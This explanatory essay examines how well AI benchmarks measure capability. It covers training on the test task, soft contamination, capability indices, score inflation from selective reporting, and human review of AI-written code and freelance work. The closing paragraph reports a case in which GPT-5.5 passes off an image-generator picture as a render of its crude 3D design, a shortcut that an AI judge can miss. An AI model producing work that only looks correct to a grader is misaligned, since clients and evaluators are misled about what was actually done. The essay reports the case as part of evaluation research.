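A model that has never seen a test question may still have been trained on thousands of similar ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which left runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly propose giving every model the same practice before comparing scores.

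They tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Around November 2023, developers began to describe practices that brought training closer to such tests, so the researchers compared models from before and after that date with

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

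*A* is accuracy and *C* is the computing used in training. Accuracy stays at the guessing rate *r* until computing reaches the threshold *c<sub>e</sub>*, then rises at rate *α*. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and *ε* is noise. The important number is *θ*, the newer models' lead over older ones trained with equal computing. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also created a similar lead by giving the practice material to one set of older models and withholding it from an identical set. The models that practised scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU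 and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K.

Another experiment changed only the format. On ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, a model's answer is usually the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on either test when scored this way, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the researchers listed the answers as lettered options. The questions and answers were the same both times, so newer models led because they were better at multiple choice, not because they had memorised answers. On MMLU, which usually has lettered options, newer models led by 6.8 points with them and 0.8 without.

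The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems probably teach mathematics as well as the format. Equal scores after this training show that the older models could learn as much as the newer ones, but not that they already knew as much beforehand. A buyer who uses a model without further training may also care little why it is better, as long as the buyer's tasks resemble those the model was trained on.

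Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid part of this problem with much lighter practice. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn what form the answer should take. It then answers each test question many times and gets a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question, so it never sees the correct answers to the test. To check that models were not just adapting to particular questions, the researchers trained them on half of a test and compared their scores on the two halves, which were nearly the same.

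They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, and to versions of it that other teams had trained further to reason better. Those versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but the lead almost disappeared after all the models had equal practice. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model and kept a consistent advantage.

Lack of practice can also hide a model's ability. Wang and Heckel had base models diagnose hospital patients from their history, examinations and laboratory results. The models scored low at first, but after practice they were about as accurate as human doctors.

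The effect of practice therefore persisted in 2026, at least in small models. Only the leading companies can run the same experiment on their newest systems, because it requires changing the model's parameters, which they keep private.

### Memorised items, practised formats and skill

Training on old questions can also improve a model's answers to fresh ones, which are meant to rule out memorisation. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually screen training data for matching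 text, which misses most of these duplicates. The best single screening method removed only 6.5% of them.

The team then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half the model had not seen, but it did not rise on a related test of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, a gain that extends to new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on texts that were only similar to the MuSR items had almost no effect.

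At a more realistic rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, the gain on unseen MuSR items was still 10 to 11 points. That rate is estimated from other benchmarks, because the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The comparison tests might also have missed a small improvement in reasoning, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories, where guessing would give about 24%.

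A model that does equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k has therefore passed a test for memorised items, but it may still owe part of both scores to practice on problems of that type. Different alterations can help to separate the causes:

| Change | Score due to memorised items | Score due to practised formats | Score due to skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same format | Falls | Holds | Holds |
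| Same questions, new format | May fall | Falls | Mostly holds |
| Related test, new questions and format | Falls | Falls | Mostly holds |
| Equal practice for every model | Lead remains | Lead shrinks | Lead remains |

Real scores mix all three, and whether something counts as a practised format or a skill depends partly on what the test is for. Choosing between lettered options is a distraction in a test of knowledge, but fixing reported bugs in Python code is both a benchmark format and part of many programmers' jobs.

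### Unfamiliar programming languages

In programming, a researcher can run this kind of experiment by keeping the task and changing the language. If models mostly reproduce code they have seen, they should do much worse in languages with little public code. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) test this idea with five deliberately odd languages, including Brainfuck and Shakespeare, which they chose partly because developers have no commercial reason to train for them. They argue that near-perfect scores in ordinary languages increasingly reflect memorisation. But Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, which makes it extremely awkward to write. A low score in it could reflect that awkwardness as much as a lack of skill.

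Ada, a practical language with relatively little public code, allows a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI uses it in MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with the research organisation METR. The model must rebuild an entire program from its documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run but whose source code it can't see. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of these so that a model can't pass by storing the answers. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI has models rebuild each of 15 programs twice, generally once in the popular language Go and once in Ada.

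Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) reported that models do "nearly as well" on MirrorCode in rarely used languages as in common ones. This is good evidence against the idea that AI can program only by imitating large amounts of code in the same language. The tasks are far longer than anything in GSM8K. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which still counts as a failure because the benchmark's pass mark is all of them.

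Changing the language does not fully rule out memory. The original programs are open source, so a model may have seen them in training and could write a remembered design in Ada. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for success, though Epoch AI accepts that it may have contributed.

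MirrorCode is also fairer to unexpected methods than SWE-bench. Its grader compares only what the program prints, so a model can organise the code in any way and doesn't have to guess the name of a hidden function. This works because the original program determines the correct output in advance.

### Altered tests and real work

That precision also limits what a high MirrorCode score implies. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark at Epoch AI, says the model "really knows absolutely everything the program has to do". Clients rarely provide that much detail. They leave things out, change their minds and care about qualities that no test checks, such as whether another programmer can maintain the code.

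The experiments with school mathematics have a similar limit. If a model does as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, the old score was a fair estimate of how it handles problems of that kind. The model may still be a poor tutor, because a tutor has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and neither test measures that, however the problems are reworded. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says only that models that do well on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, can probably answer similar questions. A high score does not show whether they can do research.

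Companies can test models on tasks from their own work. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends running two models on five to ten everyday tasks, with the same tools and instructions, and repeating the comparison when a new version appears. The article argues that benchmark scores improve faster than results in ordinary use, but gives no measurements to support this. Five to ten tasks are too few to detect a small difference between models, but they may be enough to show that the higher-scoring model can't use the company's own software.

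## Statistical studies across many models and benchmarks

Rewriting a test and rerunning models on it takes money and access to the models. A cheaper method is to collect published scores for hundreds of models and look for patterns. These can show whether models that do well in mathematics also do well in programming, and whether one number can sum up both.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Published scores are hard to combine because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. New benchmarks replace saturated ones, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

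The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m* and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The slope *α<sub>b</sub>* controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty, and *σ* is the S-shaped logistic curve, which keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

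On a benchmark with slope 2 and difficulty 1, models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. Each model is one unit better than the last, but the first step adds 38 points and the second only 10. Someone who saw only the scores might think progress had almost stopped.

In practice, Epoch AI starts with the scores and estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose the model with capability 2 scores 50% on a harder test with the same slope, which means that test has difficulty 2. A newer model that scores 88% on the harder test then has capability 3, and should score 98% on the easier test, even though it was never tested on it.

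The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues originally set the difficulty of one old benchmark to 0, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the zero is arbitrary.

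The same improvement in a model can produce different score gains on tests with different slopes. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A rise from 140 to 150 on the index should take a model from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The improvement would look more than twice as large if only the ARC-AGI result were reported.

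Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do, and say they used one for simplicity. It still predicts scores fairly well. In their data, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

### What the general factor could be

A single number works this well because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores and called the dimension behind it the general factor.

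Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because models have a common ability, such as keeping track of a long argument, that helps with nearly every task. Another explanation is that developers work on every tested area at once. A company that wants its new model to do well in mathematics, programming, science and law gathers training data for all four, so those scores rise together even if the skills are unrelated.

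Both explanations predict the correlations that Epoch AI found. They make different predictions about tasks that no developer prepared for, where only a common ability should help.

There is some evidence for a common ability. Wang and Heckel found that models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, but that the rankings became much more similar once every model had had equal practice. Uneven preparation had apparently made a shared skill harder to see. The result can't show that this skill extends beyond mathematics to fields such as law or medicine.

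Other results suggest that developers' priorities shape the scores. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues' equation predicted, and several scored lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar capability scale and checked it against models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but on chess puzzles it was only 0.10. Developers plausibly have little commercial reason to train models for chess, although a single benchmark is limited evidence.

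A single scale also loses information. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted equations of this type to 102 models on six benchmarks. One scale shared by all six worked worse than a separate scale for each.

Release dates complicate all of these comparisons. Across 757 models, Zhu's capability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date. Any two things that improve every year will correlate if the sample covers enough years. Phone cameras and screens have both improved since 2010, so their quality correlates strongly across all phones sold since then, even if this year's best camera and best screen are on different phones. A buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other, and a correlation across several years of models is much less informative for that choice.

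The same caution applies to one of the better arguments for the index, which is that it tracks METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long people take over the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for single benchmarks, so the combined score is a better guide to time horizon than a typical benchmark. But newer models have both higher capability scores and longer time horizons, so some of that 85% reflects only the passage of time.

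### Separating size from ability

Larger models, meaning those with more parameters, tend to do better at everything. Kearns (2025) tested whether the general factor is really a measure of size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. The data covered 4,395 models on a public leaderboard and 19 reasoning tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard.

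The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from the model's size alone, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation, but most of it remained.

Kearns also used factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus error:

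$$\text{score}_i = \ell_{i1}F_1 + \ell_{i2}F_2 + \dots + e_i.$$

The weight *ℓ<sub>i1</sub>* measures how strongly task *i* depends on the first factor. In the standard version of the analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size accounted for 47% of the differences in that factor. Kearns concluded that the "artificial general ability" earlier researchers had reported mostly reflected model size.

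That conclusion goes too far. Older children read better and run faster than younger ones, and the two skills are less closely related among children of the same age, but older children are still better at both. Similarly, a model's size may give it a common ability, in which case removing the effect of size also removes some of that ability.

Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, changes the standard analysis by using an S-curve like the one in the ECI and letting an AI model's size influence each hidden factor. This analysis found three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps.

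Kearns says that including size showed the single factor to be an illusion. But the thesis also reports a version with the S-curve and without size, in which the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The S-curve therefore seems to explain why the single factor disappeared. If so, the number of abilities researchers find in benchmark scores depends partly on the shape they assume for the relation between ability and score.

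Kearns also tested the new analysis's predictions by holding out one task at a time, using the lower 80% of its scores to learn how the task related to the hidden factors, and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and the new method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). BIG-Bench Hard is also a narrow collection of rather artificial puzzles, as Kearns acknowledges, so the three factors may not appear in other kinds of work.

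### Capability has no natural unit

Even if there is a general ability, measuring how much of it a model has requires a unit that represents the same amount anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has such a unit. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

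The ECI turns unequal steps in score into equal steps in capability, but Lewis objects that the assumed S-curve produces the equal steps. In the earlier example, models that score 50%, 88% and 98% are exactly one unit apart on the logistic curve. Another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, looks almost identical on a graph but makes the second step 22% smaller than the first. The three scores are not enough to choose between the curves. Larger collections of scores can help only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which Lewis considers doubtful.

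Lewis accepts that changing the curve makes little difference to the overall pattern. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time. If progress slowed, designers would probably write tests that pick out finer differences, which could make small improvements look large. The slopes in the index are meant to correct for this, but that correction again relies on the assumed curve.

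*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a single test. FrontierMath had 300 problems in its three main tiers, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that 60 similar problems needed. Combining many benchmarks may not cancel out such distortions, because the benchmarks aren't independent. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might amount to only about three separate pieces of evidence.

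The choice of unit can decide whether progress looks steady or explosive. In Ho and colleagues' data, the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. They also found an approximate conversion to time horizon *T*:

$$T = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

Adding 0.55 to *C* multiplies *T* by *e*<sup>3.69 × 0.55</sup>, or about 7.6. When capability rises at a steady rate, the same models' time horizons therefore grow exponentially.

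Lizka trusts time horizons more than most benchmark scores because hours mean something outside the test. Lewis replies, in effect, that hours are no better as a unit of ability. If they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. They can both be right. Hours are a sensible unit for a manager deciding how long a job to give an AI, who doesn't need a unit of general ability. But a graph of time horizons or benchmark scores can mislead when someone uses it to argue that AI itself is speeding up or slowing down.

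### How selection inflates scores

Developers choose which scores to publish and which version of a model to release, partly basing the second choice on scores. Published scores therefore may not be the honest samples of each model's ability that the discussion so far has assumed. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. With benchmarks, this can happen through luck alone.

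Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, all equally good, and gives each a test of 500 questions. Each variant really has a 50% chance on any question. The standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/500} = 0.022$, or 2.2 points, so some variants will score 48% and others 53%. The company publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

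$$E[\max(s_1, \dots, s_n)] = t + k_n \times \text{SE},$$

where *t* is the true score and *k<sub>n</sub>* is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants *k* is 1.54, so the published score will be about 3.4 points too high on average.

| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points |
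| 27 | 4.5 points |

Inflation of this size can reverse a ranking. If a rival's model is truly 2 points better and the rival tests it only once, the first company would score higher about 26% of the time by testing a single variant, and about 70% of the time by picking the best of ten.

The calculation assumes that luck affects each variant independently. Variants that answer the same 500 questions share some luck, because a question that suits one often suits the others. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for ten variants drops to 2.4 points. Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner is often better than average, but its score still tends to overstate its ability. The company could correct this by retesting the winner on new questions and publishing only the second result.

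*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the same logistic curve as the ECI, but each model faces another model instead of a benchmark. The researchers found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and withhold the results they didn't like. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Different users vote on each variant, so much of the luck is independent, as in the calculation above. The researchers confirmed, with simulations and with variants they submitted themselves, that choosing the best of several variants raises the published rating.

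"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a second advantage, which is access to Arena data. Every vote comes with a prompt that shows what the site's users ask for, and the paper estimates that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all this data. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Unlike lucky selection, this training does make the model better at something, even if only at pleasing users of one website.

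Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their submitted models less often than its proprietary rivals. Their proposals would still help any leaderboard. They want the site to publish every result and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Based on the table above, the limit alone would leave more than half of the inflation that ten variants cause, so publishing every result matters more.

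Published scores also help companies attract money, and economists have begun to study the connection. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines how benchmarks that developers can mine affect the funding of new AI.

Combining many benchmarks averages out random errors, but not the upward bias from reporting only the best attempts. If a developer reports the best of ten attempts on each of 41 benchmarks, the average is still 3.4 points too high. Developers supplied about 26% of the scores behind Zhu's capability scale, and 40% of those on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones.

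### Rankings that survive and levels that do not

If every company inflated its scores by the same amount, the scores would be too high but would still rank the models correctly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have worked roughly this way for decades. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory required researchers to keep test data secret. They published it online instead, and the field still made rapid progress by competing on it.

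Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracy doesn't. The order of popular image-recognition models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, largely matches their order on ImageNet. The most striking evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset which researchers built from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

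Hardt explains that the argument is weaker for language models. The ImageNot researchers trained every design on the same data, but companies prepare their language models for benchmarks to different degrees. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it, as Hardt and two colleagues did in experiments on GSM8K and MMLU.

Another problem, familiar from voting theory, is that adding weak models can change which model leads when tests are combined by average rank. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses to it on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models are then added, and they finish last on the first two tests but between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak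 models can also reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks. The ECI avoids this problem because it uses scores instead of average ranks.

Zhu's study offers a direct test of whether rankings can hold while levels shift. Zhu wanted to know how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of capability, and fitted this equation to the prices that companies charge for text and code:

$$\log p = a + \beta\theta + \delta_t + \varepsilon.$$

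Here *p* is a model's price per token (a word or part of a word), *θ* is its capability, and *β* is how much more buyers pay for extra capability. The month effect *δ<sub>t</sub>* tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. The posted prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. New models kept offering more capability at similar prices, so the price of a given capability fell faster.

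How much faster depends on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link its older and newer parts. Zhu found that six of them behaved differently for models from different years, even among models of equal overall capability, which could mean that newer models had seen the questions. Zhu removed the six and calculated everything again. The new scale ranked 496 models almost exactly as the old one had, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price decline slowed. Zhu calculated it with three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates:

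| Handling of errors in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten benchmarks | Without the six | Change in log points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimates as exact | 59% | 32% | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Average over many plausible values | 40% | 29% | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The price index changed because it depends on the distances between models, not just their order. If three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and a new scale puts them at 1, 1.2 and 3, their order stays the same but the gap between the first two shrinks from 1 to 0.2. In Zhu's data, with the estimates treated as exact, the new spacing cut *β* from 1.00 to 0.48, so each gain in capability counted about half as much in the price calculation.

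Zhu chose the method in the last row of the table before seeing the results, and its interval includes zero, so by the study's main standard the slowdown could be chance. Zhu doesn't know which of the three methods is correct. The comparison also doesn't prove that the six benchmarks were contaminated, because models from different years differ in many other ways.

The correlation of 0.998 is also less reassuring than it looks. The formula for a rank correlation is

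$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of places that model *i* moves and *n* is the number of models. With 496 models, a value of 0.998 allows a typical move of about nine places. That hardly matters to someone who wants to separate strong models from weak ones, but a buyer choosing among the top five could find them in a different order.

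## Expert judgement of finished work

Comparing scores across benchmarks can show whether the benchmarks rank models consistently, but not how useful a model with a given score would be to someone who needs work done. Measuring that requires a criterion outside the tests, such as whether a client, editor or manager would accept the work, which they already decide every day about work done by people. Several groups have now had people judge AI output by this standard.

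### Maintainers and AI-written code

On SWE-bench Verified, a code change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In a real open-source project, the programmers who maintain it also read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR compared maintainers' decisions with the test results in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

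Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests had rejected any good work.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, so their opinions of AI could not easily affect the verdict. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that they were to ignore missing tests. Contributors usually have to supply tests with their code, so this exception made the standard easier for the models to meet.

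Reviewers can disagree even about good work, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means "as acceptable as the human changes". If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 0.50.$$

This makes sense if maintainers turn down about a third of good changes, roughly at random. A model whose changes are good half the time would then get 0.5 × 0.68 = 34% of them accepted, and dividing by 0.68 recovers the 50%. The method also requires that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept one bad change in ten, the same 34% means only about 41% of the model's changes are good.

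The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points lower. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Uncertainty about the baseline can't explain the whole gap, since even a baseline of 55% would leave about 16 points.

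To check whether the maintainers were just fussy about finishing touches, METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of what the automatic grader gave them.

When maintainers rejected a change that had passed the tests, they chose a main reason. Some changes did not fix the reported problem or had bugs. Others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models, which a buyer who compared only test scores would have missed. Claude Opus 4 got barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was substantially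 weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The maintainers found a valid solution for only one of the 27 tasks covered by the 31 changes that had failed the tests. False rejections seem much rarer here than in OpenAI's audits, which looked for faults among tasks that models kept failing. But with a sample this small, the true rate could be almost 20%. METR's three projects also don't include the two whose unfair tests OpenAI described in most detail.

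METR also estimated that the models improved about 10 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the grader's. This result is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if the analysis includes only models that led the field when they came out.

The changes were small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines, and all five models are now at least a year old. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR says that it has not found a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems.

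### Freelance projects judged as a client would

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, applied a similar standard to much larger pieces of work. Most of its 240 projects are past jobs bought from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

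An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the AI's work, because it meets the brief less well or is much worse.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's work.

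The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects with the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a rubric, a detailed list of requirements. They stopped because a deliverable could meet the requirements and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design.

The reported agreement between evaluators, more than 94%, is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because at first they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. A better test of reliability would be how often evaluators agreed on the few projects that at least one of them accepted.

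The results have changed quickly:

| Results reported | Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early accounts, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explained that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the rate would be 14.6% if Fable 5 failed the rest. The current rate of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240, so the evaluators have probably since finished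 the remaining projects.

The November figures come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which took them from Anthropic's published comparisons. Hinchcliffe cautions that 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that AI could do. When selecting projects, Mazeika and colleagues had to leave out physical work, projects that required talking to other people, and some kinds of software development that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser.

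Small differences in the table mean little. Of 240 projects, Opus 5.5 had 51 accepted and GPT-6 Astra had 50. Fable 5.2's lead of about 48 projects is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the rise since 2025 is due to the harness. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client might. The first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 a project for Fable 5, which costs more per token, and $50 for the other two models. The older scores come from earlier set-ups, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the models. The distinction may not matter much to a client who only wants the job done.

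METR's time horizons describe a model by the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. A time horizon measured on programming tasks is a poor guide to which freelance jobs a model can do, because the success rate on the index's projects did not fall as the professional's working time rose. Current models can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

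Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Only 10 of the 240 projects are public. Keeping the rest private protects against contamination, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluators on most of the work.

### Replacing the human judges

Human evaluation is slow, and the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its AI judge opened both deliverables, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. Then it judged two newer ones:

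| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's acceptance rates were two to three times too high, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results.

The judge could miss a flaw like the one in a bathroom redesign project, where the brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. In coding tests, this would be called an exploit, because the picture looked right without showing the actual design. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around, and current agents can't operate such software reliably.

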